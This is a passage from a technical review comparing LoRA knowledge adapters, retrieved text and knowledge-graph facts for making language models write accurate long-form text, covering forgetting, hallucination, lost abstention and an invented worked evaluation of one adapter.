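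The first term is the usual next-word error. The second is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and λ sets its weight (they used 1). This teacher is used only to keep the student's other predictions from changing, and unlike the teacher in context distillation, it has no extra information.

With the penalty, accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model learned 93.4% of the new facts instead of 94.6%. The two larger models ended at about 95% on the held-out facts. A penalty on the size of the weight changes helped much less. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the penalty needs to cover only the most likely tokens. The model lost about 3 points when they applied it to the 76 most likely tokens at each position, but about 10 when they applied it to 76 random tokens, the same as with no penalty. The most likely tokens include competing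 answers, such as the other countries Milan might be in.

These figures come from retraining all the weights. Kaplan and colleagues compared self-distillation with LoRA as alternatives, so the 2-point loss is not a LoRA result, though the self-distillation penalty could also be added to an adapter's training. They also tried self-distillation on 15,000 ordinary instructions and replies, where facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on known facts started at about 82%, peaked at 86.9%, and ended at 79.5% with standard training and 85.2% with the penalty. Standard training left accuracy only a few points below where it began, and the test had only 229 questions.

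### Errors around popular facts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, used LoRA throughout, and on more recent models. They built a graph of 432,562 facts, which they checked against Wikidata, and linked any two facts that share an entity. In each experiment they trained a rank-20 LoRA to accept a false replacement for a fact, such as Lyon as the capital of France. The training data had 150 questions about the replacement and 500 about other things, to limit side effects. They then tested facts between one and five links away that the model had answered correctly before, and counted how many it now got wrong:

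| Model | Correct answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.3% |

These losses are very large for a small change. In all four models, popular facts were the most likely to become wrong. A popular fact is one whose answer, such as "United States", is also the answer to many other facts. Changing a popular fact also tended to do more damage to other facts, although this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Earlier work had found that models have the most trouble learning and keeping obscure facts. The difference may be because Zhang and colleagues looked only at facts the models already had right.

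It is less certain whether the errors spread along the links in the graph. In a separate set of runs on Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9% of correct answers became wrong one link away and 74.6% did five links away, which looks more like general damage than errors spreading from fact to fact. The scoring could also exaggerate the losses, because it required an exact match with the reference, so a correct answer in a longer sentence would count as an error. Replacing a fact the model already holds is also a harsher change than adding one it lacks, and most knowledge adapters are meant to add facts.

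The study also found that similar names accounted for very few of the errors, since the correlation between similarity of spelling and turning wrong was only 0.05. This is weak evidence against Kaplan and colleagues' explanation, because spelling is a poor guide to the overlap they measured. A model may represent "Milan" and "Turin" in much the same way, even though their spellings have little in common.

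Zhang and colleagues' remedy, PopAnchor, resembles self-distillation. It adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a small set of questions about popular facts, unrelated to the fact being changed. On Qwen3.5-9B it reduced the average share of correct answers that turned wrong from 79.8% to 68.0%. Using random questions instead reduced the share to 74.7%, and using questions about rare facts reduced it to 71.6%. PopAnchor helped more when they trained in 100 changes at once from a public set, MQuAKE-CF, where the share fell from 89.7% to 41.4%. Before-and-after tests should include famous entities, because a tester who assumes the model is surest of them and checks only obscure subjects could miss the worst of the damage.

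### Errors on the trained facts themselves

An adapter can also get its own training facts wrong. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) separate two reasons why a model might answer wrongly from memory: the fact was never in the training data, or it was there but the model stored it too roughly to recall it. They consider *N* questions with *K* equally likely answers each. A model sees the answers to *M* of them and has *B* bits of memory to store them in. If *c* = *M*/*N* is the share of the questions that the model saw, they prove that its error rate on all the questions is at least

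$$c\,\delta^{*}(B/M) + (1-c)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The second term is the error from guessing on questions the model never saw. In the first term, δ\* is the lowest error rate possible with a given number of bits per fact, and it is zero when there are enough bits. With ten possible answers, each fact needs about 3.3 bits, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. If 500 facts share the same 160 bits, the model will get at least 65% of them wrong, compared with 90% for random guessing.

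To look for this pattern in real models, they trained LoRAs on made-up names, each paired with a random digit. The table gives Qwen3-8B's error rate on names that it had seen in training:

| Facts trained | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

A larger base model helped only a little. At rank 16 and 28,672 facts, Qwen3-32B still got 81.8% wrong.

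The pattern fits the theory, but the adapters probably hit a different limit from the one in the theorem. Based on the model's dimensions, a rank-4 LoRA on the three attention matrices that Wang and colleagues adapted has about 3 million weights, while 8,192 random digits contain only about 27,000 bits. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training, so longer training might have raised the limit a lot, as with the apparent saturation of LoRA memory in earlier capacity tests. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a rough proxy for memory.

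Their results on rewording matter more for writing. A 32-billion-weight model with a rank-16 LoRA, trained on 512 facts, got 3.5% of direct questions wrong, 15.2% of paraphrased questions, and 19.4% of questions that reworded the relation. At 8,192 facts, the error rates were 33.4%, 57.1% and 62.6%. Errors from overloading an adapter therefore appear first on reworded questions about its training facts, while the model still answers most direct questions correctly. Writing a biography would presumably be harder still, since nothing in the prompt resembles the training sentence.

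Related facts used less capacity than unrelated ones. The error rate was 9.1% when about 820 underlying facts determined the answers to all 8,192 questions, and 44.7% when every answer was independent.

### Guessing instead of declining

Pletenev and colleagues' table shows a different failure, in which the model stops declining to answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 15% of the questions before training, under 4% after training on one new fact, and none after training on ten. Some of the new answers were right, but a model that answers every question will also make some answers up. The model trained with the factuality method FAITH, which never declined a question after training, had the same problem.

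This supports the first of the three explanations that Kaplan and colleagues considered, that training teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows. They found little sign of it because they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before, which left out refusals that became wrong answers. A model may lose facts it knew because similar facts interfere with each other, and make up facts it never knew because it has learned to always answer.

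Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied where that habit comes from in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When a model can't learn the right answer to a training question, it can still reduce its error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. They proposed that the model later responds to any unfamiliar question with a blind guess of this kind.

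They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B by changing only the answers to unfamiliar training questions. On a multiple-choice exam, they set the answer to every unfamiliar question to B or C, each half the time. The trained model still answered familiar test questions sensibly, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C. On trivia questions, they replaced the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know". The model learned to decline unfamiliar questions and still answered familiar ones. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions alike.

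A knowledge adapter trained on biographies of obscure people risks learning to give confident dates for unfamiliar names, because most of its unfamiliar examples consist of precise dates and places. Hosen's study-abroad adviser, which was trained on fluent answers that were sometimes false, may have learned a similar habit along with the false statements.

Kang and colleagues then trained the model to write biographies and plot summaries, longer texts for which "I don't know" would be a poor substitute. The model first learned to imitate reference texts, and was then trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that receive a higher reward. Each true claim added 2 points to the reward and each false one subtracted 3, so adding a claim raised the expected reward only if it was more than 60% likely to be true. Checking every text with FActScore would have been too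 slow, so they trained a second model to predict the reward.

That second model could make mistakes of the same kind. Trained on texts by GPT-3.5, it saw true claims about subjects it knew nothing about, and it learned to give unfamiliar claims high marks. Trained on texts from Llama 2 itself, it mostly saw unfamiliar claims that were false, and it became stricter. The table shows the share of true claims in the final texts:

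| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| Adding rewards from the GPT-3.5-trained judge | 53% | 54% |
| Adding rewards from the stricter judge | 64% | 80% |

With the stricter judge, the model wrote at least as many true claims as after imitation alone, and far fewer false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only by imitation invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the stricter judge wrote only that it is a series of short films with puppets. Kang and colleagues studied fine-tuning in general and weren't trying to add facts. Their results suggest that training texts for a knowledge adapter should leave out or hedge details the adapter is unlikely to learn, but nobody seems to have tested this.

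A tester can easily detect lost abstention by asking the model about people who don't exist, with and without the adapter, and counting how often it declines to answer. Training an adapter on real chemists adds no information about invented ones, so the model should decline as often with the adapter as without it.

### Lost reasoning

Training an adapter on new facts can also weaken a model's other skills. Pletenev and colleagues found that their LoRAs lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, particularly when they added ten rewordings or ten known facts to the training data for each new fact. In *PALoRA*, Bilgin, Barry and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 LoRAs on up to 1,000 trivia facts that the models didn't know, then tested the models on tasks that require several steps, using GSM8K for school maths and MBPP for short programming problems. After 1,000 facts, Llama-3.1-8B's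 score fell from 78.5% to 72.3% on GSM8K and from 70.7% to 64.6% on MBPP. The model could recall only 61.7% of the new facts. Mistral-7B lost about 5 points on GSM8K but none on MBPP.

Their method, PALoRA, tries to keep the new facts out of the parts of the model that matter for reasoning:

1. Split each feed-forward matrix into a sum of simple components, each with its own strength and its own output direction (a singular value decomposition).
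2. Train the model on maths problems by adjusting only the strengths.
3. Mark the 64 components in each matrix whose strength changed most.
4. Train the LoRA on the new facts, with a penalty on any correction that writes along the marked directions.

After training on 1,000 facts with PALoRA, the model recalled 62.6% of them and scored 81.1% on GSM8K. This GSM8K score is higher than the one before any training because the model kept some of its gain from the maths practice in step 2, which had raised the score to 83.9%. A fairer comparison is the loss from training on the facts, which was 2.7 points with PALoRA and 6.2 with plain LoRA. A test of which components to protect gives better evidence that the method works. GSM8K accuracy was 80.1% when the marked components were protected, 77.6% with the 64 strongest, and 72.6% with 64 random ones.

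The method still has a trade-off between recall of new facts and performance on other tasks. When Bilgin and colleagues raised the LoRA's rank from 8 to 64, recall of the new facts rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.0% to 69.4%.

Some of the loss may simply come from the short answers in the training data. The adapters were trained on trivia questions with answers of a word or two, so the model may have learned to stop writing out its working on maths problems. A tester who sees GSM8K scores fall can check this by reading some of the answers. If the steps are missing, the adapter has changed how the model answers, and training on texts with longer answers may help. If the steps are there but wrong, the adapter has damaged the model's reasoning, and the model is likely to do worse on reports that combine several facts too.

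## Putting retrieved text or graph facts in the prompt instead

Putting facts in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so adding facts about new chemists cannot make it forget old ones. Researchers have also tested retrieval on long text far more often than adapters. In the hardest of the 2026 tests, web search cut the share of badly sourced claims by 29% for one model and by half for another. It changed very little on ordinary questions that strong models could already answer. Retrieval can also fail, and its errors are easy to miss because the text often comes with citations.

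### Early comparisons

Kalai and colleagues list four studies from 2020 to 2025 in which retrieval or web search reduced hallucinations. The studies include the 2020 paper that named retrieval-augmented generation and Shuster and colleagues' 2021 work on dialogue.

Min and colleagues made an early comparison on longer text when they introduced FActScore. Besides InstructGPT and ChatGPT, they scored biographies by PerplexityAI, a service that combines a language model with a commercial search engine. The percentages of claims below cover only the biographies that each system agreed to write:

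| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | No | No | Yes |
| Requests declined | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported claims (FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Unsupported claims | 43% | 32% | 12% |
| Irrelevant claims | 14% | 10% | 16% |
| Supported claims per request (approximate) | 11 | 17 | 26 |

The last row counts a declined request as zero. PerplexityAI wrote about 50% more supported claims per request than ChatGPT, so its higher precision did not come from saying less. But the two services ran on different models, so search may not explain the whole gap.

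Everyone in the test had a Wikipedia page, so a system that copied from the right page would have scored close to 100%. PerplexityAI fell short partly because it copied search results that had little to do with the person, and more of its failed claims were irrelevant than unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the unsupported claims. Thirteen contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. For example, one biography said the baseball player Eric Hacker was his league's Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia he was Pitcher of the Week. Seven were facts that the relevant page should have mentioned but didn't, and five were opinions.

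PerplexityAI uses retrieval, but its precision in biographies was about half as high for the least-known people as for the best known, whereas earlier studies of short questions had found that retrieval kept accuracy steady even for obscure subjects.

### The same model with search on and off

Later studies tested the same model on the same questions with and without search. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. For the first three subjects, the tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims. A judge program split these answers into claims, fetched the full text of the sources, including PDFs, and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. In programming,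 an answer failed if it contained an invented package, function or installation command.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

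Search helped a great deal on research and medicine, but it did not help GPT-5.2 on law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on programming. The legal questions came mostly from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 audit of commercial legal research tools, so they resemble what lawyers might ask. Both models now have stronger successors, which may do better.

These percentages count true claims with the wrong source attached as well as false claims. A model without search has to remember its sources, so part of the improvement is in the citations. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The share of claims that their source did not support was much higher without search and fell by a smaller proportion, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5.

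Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they often could not read the papers they cited. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude, which tended to cite encyclopedic pages. This probably explains some of the difference between the two models.

In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit on questions that people had actually put to chatbots, such as when the first child labour law passed. An automatic fact-checker split each answer into claims and looked for evidence on the web. With search, the share of supported claims rose only from 89.0% to 89.6% for GPT-5.4, and fell from 87.8% to 85.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, clearly improved, from 86.7% to 91.6%, which cut its share of unsupported claims by more than a third. The statistical test looked only for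 improvements, so it does not show whether Claude's drop was more than chance.

A likely reason for these results is that the two larger models already knew most of the answers. Source quality does not explain them, since Gemini fetched the smallest share of highly credible sources on these questions (63.2%, compared with 77.0% for GPT-5.4) but improved the most.

In a third comparison, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 real prompts and let each decide when to search. They then disabled search and reran the prompts for which each model had searched. Another model rated the answers for accuracy and completeness on a scale up to 5.

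| Model | Prompts it searched on | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Completeness without search | Completeness with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 | 2.56 | 3.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 | 3.57 | 4.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.47 |

Search raised completeness for all four models, even where it did not raise accuracy. The rating model came within one point of human raters only 67–77% of the time, so it is a coarse measure of half-point differences. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost a little accuracy with search both here and in WildSEEK. It searched on 83% of the prompts, compared with 14% for GPT-5.3, and many of its searches may have brought in text it didn't need.

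Search therefore seems to help most when the model lacks the facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) identifies questions about obscure subjects and questions that require several connected facts as hard to answer without search. Comparisons of retrieval with adapters should use these kinds of questions.

### How retrieval goes wrong

Suppose a search system can look up the invented chemist Ada Renholm, whose encyclopedia entry has her born in Uppsala in 1878. Its biography of her could still fail in several ways:

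| Failure | What happens in the biography | How a tester can spot it |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the entry | The model writes from memory or declines | The entry is missing from the search log |
| The entry covers only part of her life | The model makes up a university and a date of death | Some claims have no match in the retrieved text |
| The model keeps its earlier belief | It gives 1874, although the entry gives 1878 | The model gives the same wrong date without search |
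| A citation does not support its sentence | It cites the entry for a Nobel Prize | The cited page does not mention a prize |
| The model leaves evidence out | It never mentions her research | A list of facts from the entry has many gaps |

*Look It Up* (2025) examined short questions for which models chose to use web search. It found that the main risk was the search failing to find what the model needed, and a substantial share of the answers stayed wrong. Search also turned some right answers wrong. Of the questions each model had answered correctly without search, GPT-5 mini got 26 of 244 wrong with search, GPT-5 got 22 of 237 wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 28 of 230 wrong. These losses of 9–12% are small next to the possible gains, and some may be ordinary variation between runs, but they are not negligible.

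A tester cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the search missed the page or the model misread it. *LongSearchEval* (2026) describes a program that goes back through everything a model looked at and marks where the relevant evidence appeared. Across 100 web-search tasks and 16 models, human reviewers agreed with 94.5% of the program's judgments on a sample of answers. In another sample, they confirmed 311 of its 317 links to earlier evidence. The links show that the model had already been given the evidence, but they do not identify the step at which it first went wrong.

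*Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Large models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did very well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it wasn't. Smaller models often made mistakes or declined even when the text was sufficient. The paper also tried using a sufficiency check to help decide when a model should decline.

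This problem is almost unavoidable in long text, because no single passage is likely to cover Renholm's education, career and death. Search also does not remove the incentive for models to guess, which Kalai and colleagues describe.

A model given the right passage can still write from memory instead. In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a plain retrieval system on RAGChecker, a set of about 4,000 questions from ten public datasets. The system's faithfulness, the share of its claims that the retrieved text supports, was 45.3%. Some of the remaining claims may have been true, but they did not come from the documents.

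Testers can check whether the model is using the passage by editing it, for instance by changing Renholm's birth year to 1890. If the biography still says 1874, the model is relying on its weights. The same check shows whether a correction to the documents will appear in the generated text.

A cited source may not support the sentence it is attached to. Min and colleagues found that 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had a citation, as did 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so in that system a citation was no guide to whether a sentence was true. HalluHard describes an answer that correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed this error.

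Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in the models' first answers also came up again in later answers. Amani and colleagues found that some claims came from pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. Claims that seemed to come from the model's memory were less accurate than the rest.

**The model leaves out what it found.** On LongFact, plain retrieval included only 49.6% of the facts that a complete answer should contain. Wang and colleagues tried to raise this with a training method called RioRAG:

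1. For each question, a program fetches web pages and extracts short facts from each one.
2. It merges duplicates into a single checklist.
3. The model writes an answer, and its reward depends on how many of the checklist's facts appear in it.

$$r = \frac{\text{checklist facts in the answer}}{\text{all checklist facts}} \times \exp\left[-k\left(\frac{l-l_0}{\tau}\right)^{m}\right]$$

The second factor applies only if the answer's length *l* exceeds an allowed length *l*₀. The parameters *k*, τ and *m* then set how quickly the reward falls. If the pages on Renholm give ten facts and a short biography uses six, the reward is 0.6. Adding the other four facts raises the reward only if the biography does not become too long.

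After the model was trained on 10,000 questions with no model answers, its recall on LongFact rose to 72.8%. On RAGChecker, recall rose from 38.3% to 66.3%, and faithfulness rose from 45.3% to 58.2%. The training rewarded something close to what the tests measured, but the test questions came from other sources. For someone who wants more informative text, this method is an alternative to training the facts into the model, because the model learns to use whatever documents it receives.

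### Looking up facts in a knowledge graph

A program can also retrieve triples from a knowledge graph. Most systems do this in four steps:

1. Find the graph entities that the question mentions. "Dante" has to lead to the poet and not to someone else with the same name.
2. Collect the triples around those entities, often up to two links away.
3. Keep the most relevant ones, since the full set is usually far too large for a prompt.
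4. Write the remaining triples as text and place them in the prompt with the question.

Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, tested putting graph facts in the prompt on 850 open-ended questions that required paragraph-length answers, such as why Nixon resigned or how Steve Jobs and Bill Gates differed as leaders. The facts came from DBpedia, where the triples within two links of a question's entities took up 348,715 tokens on average. Ranking the entities by how closely they were connected to the question cut this to 2,452 tokens.

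The program then gave each remaining entity and relation a prize for its similarity to the question. The top *k* received prizes from *k* down to 1, and the rest received nothing. A path through the graph scored the sum of its prizes minus a cost for each link:

$$S = \sum_{\text{entities}} p + \sum_{\text{links}} p - \sum_{\text{links}} c$$

Say that *k* is 5, each link costs 1, and the question is about Dante's writing. If "Dante" and "wrote" each earn 5 and "Divine Comedy" earns 4, the path that joins them scores 5 + 5 + 4 − 1 = 13. Going one link further, to the language of the poem, would add a cost of 1 and perhaps no prize, so the longer path would score 12. Sui and colleagues compared three ways of choosing facts: separate triples, paths, and one connected piece of the graph. They also tested a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages. These are the FActScores:

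| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 50.2 | 45.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 69.5 | 65.7 | Not reported |
| Separate triples | 72.5 | 67.7 | 62.4 |
| Paths | 75.6 | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Connected piece of the graph | 75.3 | 70.1 | 65.4 |

Every kind of retrieval raised precision by at least 14 points, compared with four to five points for the adapter that Ramesh and colleagues tested on Wikipedia articles. The models and questions were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. A judge model also rated GPT-4o's answers as more comprehensive with retrieval, at 69.2 with Wikipedia passages and 76.6 with the connected piece of the graph, compared with 65.4 with no added facts.

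It is less certain that graphs work better than text. DBpedia could answer all the questions, and the program started from the entities named in them, whereas the Wikipedia system had to find its own passages. The Wikipedia system also reasoned step by step as it searched, and step-by-step reasoning without retrieval slightly lowered GPT-4o's score, to 54.3. When GPT-4o combined separate triples with step-by-step reasoning, it scored 71.5, only two points more than the Wikipedia system. A fairer comparison would give the text system passages about the same entities, in a prompt of the same length.

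The size of the gain also depends on the source used to check the claims. When a program checked them with Google searches instead of Wikipedia, GPT-4o scored 82.5% alone, 87.4% with passages and 90.8% with the connected piece. The order is the same as with Wikipedia, but the gains are much smaller, probably because the web supports many claims that Wikipedia leaves out.

Sui and colleagues also damaged the graph by deleting links, pointing them at the wrong entities, swapping relations between triples or replacing a relation with a similar but wrong one. Giving the model separate triples or paths still beat giving it no graph until about half of the links were wrong, and giving it a connected piece of the graph held up better. When the damage changed the relations' meaning, graph facts still helped as long as fewer than 40% were wrong. The decline shows that the content of the facts mattered.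 However, this damage was random, while errors in a real graph may cluster around obscure subjects, where the model is least able to notice them.

### Checking a draft against the graph

A graph can also help correct text the model has already written. Suppose a program turns a draft about Renholm into triples. If the draft has (Renholm, born in, 1874) and the graph has 1878, the program can prompt the model to correct the date. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes two similar methods from 2024. KGR looks up facts in a graph to guide a revision, and GraphEval checks each triple in a draft against a supplied text.

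Their own method checks short answers. A language model received the part of the graph relevant to each question and had to answer with entities from it, or decline. Even so, many of the answers were wrong:

| Test set | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, simple questions | 47.9% | 46.2% | 5.8% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 21.7% | 55.1% | 23.1% |
| PUGG, in Polish | 24.9% | 62.9% | 12.2% |

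Sawczyn and colleagues attribute such errors to models answering from memory instead of the graph, or misreading how the graph's facts connect. The table does not separate these causes, and the retrieved part of the graph may sometimes have lacked the right answer. Restricting a model to names in the graph did not ensure that its answers were true.

KG-Guard adds the question to the graph as a node, links it to the entities the question mentions, and marks the entities the model proposed as answers. A small network then passes information along the links and labels each proposed answer right or wrong. When the model had to retry the flagged answers, the combined precision and recall of its answers rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points. But the network has to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and Sawczyn and colleagues trained a new one for each combination of model and search method.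 It judges lists of names, so checking a biography would require first splitting the text into claims.

*Enhancing Large Language Models with Pseudo- and Multisource- Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes a method that has the model draft its own small graph, verifies the graph, and then has the model answer. The test set that included open-ended questions had only 50 questions, so the results are weak evidence about longer text.

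### What a graph leaves out

The check on Renholm's birth year works because the graph contains that year. If the draft also mentions a Nobel Prize and the graph has no triple about prizes, the program can't determine whether the claim is false or the graph is incomplete. Abdallah, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) write in *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* that standard tests of graph question answering hide this problem by assuming that every answer is in the graph. They study graphs that are incomplete or still changing, where a system has to infer the missing facts.

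Knowledge graphs have larger gaps in specialised subjects. Sui and colleagues warn that results with DBpedia may not carry over to fields that need their own graph. They caution too that they kept the graph fixed, while real facts change. Retrieval can also leave out facts that the graph contains. To limit the amount of retrieved material on the Polish test set, Sawczyn and colleagues excluded every entity with more than 1,000 connections. This probably removed many countries and large cities, which biographies often mention.

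Triples also leave out reasons. If a graph holds only the place and date of Dante's exile, the model has to explain from memory why he was exiled and how exile influenced his poems. Graph facts are therefore a good source for the dates and names in a biography, and retrieved text can supply the reasons.

### Cost, corrections and sources

An adapter moves most of the work to training, while retrieval repeats some of it for every request:

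| | Retrieved text | Graph facts | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work beforehand | Index the documents | Build or obtain a graph | Generate training text and train the weights |
| Work for each request | Search and read passages | Find entities, choose triples and read them | Little, unless a program must choose among adapters |
| Correcting a fact | Edit the document and index it again | Edit the triple | Train again |
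| Finding a claim's source | Follow the citation and check it | Look up the triple | No direct way |

The time and computation needed for retrieval depend on how much searching the task requires. Amani and colleagues found that, when chatbots searched, they typically sent two to four queries per prompt, though some prompts led to more than ten. The 1,600 long search runs in *LongSearchEval* took 1,037 hours, or about 39 minutes each. Sui and colleagues' graph facts took up about 2,450 tokens per question, which would add 245 million input tokens over 100,000 requests.

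That is about as much text as the larger SPA runs used for training, and training on a token takes more computation than reading it. An adapter is therefore likely to save money only if people use it heavily and its facts rarely change. Even then, a program that uses the same document for every request can store the model's processed copy and avoid most of the repeated reading.

Retrieval has a clearer advantage when a fact needs correcting. Someone who finds the wrong birth year in Renholm's entry can change it, and the next search will return the new date. A graph makes this even simpler, because it may record the date once where a collection of documents repeats it many times. Sawczyn and colleagues also consider graphs easier to update and inspect than documents. A developer correcting an adapter has to retrain it and then retest the model, because a LoRA that changes one fact can damage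 others. Retrieval has the smaller problem that the model may ignore the correction and repeat what it learned in training, so the corrected fact still needs a test.

Retrieval also lets a reader check where a claim came from, though this takes some effort. In HalluHard, at least 93% of the references for research claims were sound when the models could search, but the cited source often did not support the claim. A useful citation therefore has to point to the exact passage, so that the reader can compare it with the claim. With a graph, the program can show the triple behind a sentence, and in many graphs the triple links to its source.

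An adapter does not give the reader a source to check. A developer who keeps one adapter per document can switch off an adapter and see whether a claim disappears, which would suggest that the adapter produced it. But this test does not show whether the document contained the claim or the model made it up in the document's style.

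## A worked test of one adapter

Suppose an archive holds 900 unpublished biographies of chemists, including one of Ada Renholm, and wants a language model that writes accurately about these chemists. A team has trained a LoRA on 150 of the biographies. To test it, the team must compare the model's long answers with and without the LoRA, and rule out other causes of any change in the scores. The archive and all its results are invented, but the same test would suit any documents that the base model has not seen.

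### Five versions of the model

The team gives the same prompts to five versions of one model, called arms:

- the base model
- the base model with a control adapter
- the base model with the knowledge adapter
- the base model with retrieved text in the prompt
- the base model with both the knowledge adapter and the retrieved text

The team trains five control adapters in the same way as the knowledge adapter, except that each uses a different 150 of the remaining biographies. It then averages the five adapters' scores for each subject. For the two arms with retrieved text, a program searches all 900 biographies and puts the best passages in the prompt. Both arms get the same passages, so any difference between them comes from the adapter.

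Each arm writes about the 150 chemists in the knowledge adapter's training documents, from prompts such as "Write a detailed biography of the chemist Ada Renholm." It also writes articles on 150 subjects that appear in none of the training documents. Many of these should be famous chemists, because training on new facts tends to damage what a model already knows about similar things. The rest can be cities, wars or diseases. The team also adds some made-up names, to see whether the adapter makes the model less likely to decline.

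The team measures every gain relative to the base model's score, which can be well above zero even on documents the model has never seen. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 37.5% of five-option questions about fictional patients without access to their records, compared with 20% for random guessing.

### Forty facts for each subject

To measure recall, the team needs a list of facts that a good biography of each chemist would contain. *Beyond Precision* describes a way to build such lists automatically:

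1. A model reads the source text a chunk at a time and writes out short, separate facts.
2. A program groups facts that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group.
3. A judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the prompt, and again for how central it is to the subject.
4. The team keeps the facts with the highest combined ratings, in this case 40.

The lists in that paper averaged 7 to 11 facts per prompt, so a list of 40 needs fairly long documents. With 40 facts, recall fluctuates less because each fact changes it by 2.5 percentage points instead of about 10. The team can also weight the facts by their ratings, so that Renholm's main discovery counts for more than the name of her school.

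The judge must then decide which of the 40 facts appear in each generated biography. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. A program that compares words will miss the film director Federico Fellini if the text calls him "Il Maestro", and may count Ingmar Bergman as present when the text is about his son. A judge model that reads both full texts at once makes other mistakes, such as matching a reference fact to itself. The paper's method takes one reference fact at a time, finds the few generated claims closest to it in wording or meaning, and has a model decide whether those claims, alone or together, state the fact.

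To measure precision, the judge checks each claim against the chemist's whole biography, not just the 40 facts. The judge's input should not show which arm wrote a text. A person should also check a sample of the judge's decisions from every arm.

### The invented results

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every true claim matches a different reference fact. In a real test, some true claims would be missing from the list and others would repeat each other. The average results per chemist are:

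| Arm | Claims | True claims | Precision | Recall (of 40 facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 15 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Control adapter | 20 | 12 | 60% | 30% |
| Knowledge adapter | 30 | 18 | 60% | 45% |
| Base model with retrieved text | 30 | 24 | 80% | 60% |
| Knowledge adapter with retrieved text | 30 | 25 | 83% | 62.5% |

Thirty claims is a realistic length. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 claims per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, so it comes to about seven sentences.

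Both adapters raise precision from 50% to 60%, but in different ways. The knowledge adapter made the model replace three false claims with true ones at the same length. The control adapter was not trained on these chemists, so its gain can't come from facts about them. It made the model write ten fewer claims, removing seven false ones and three true ones. Of the two measures, only recall distinguishes the adapters, at 45% for the knowledge adapter and 30% for the control.

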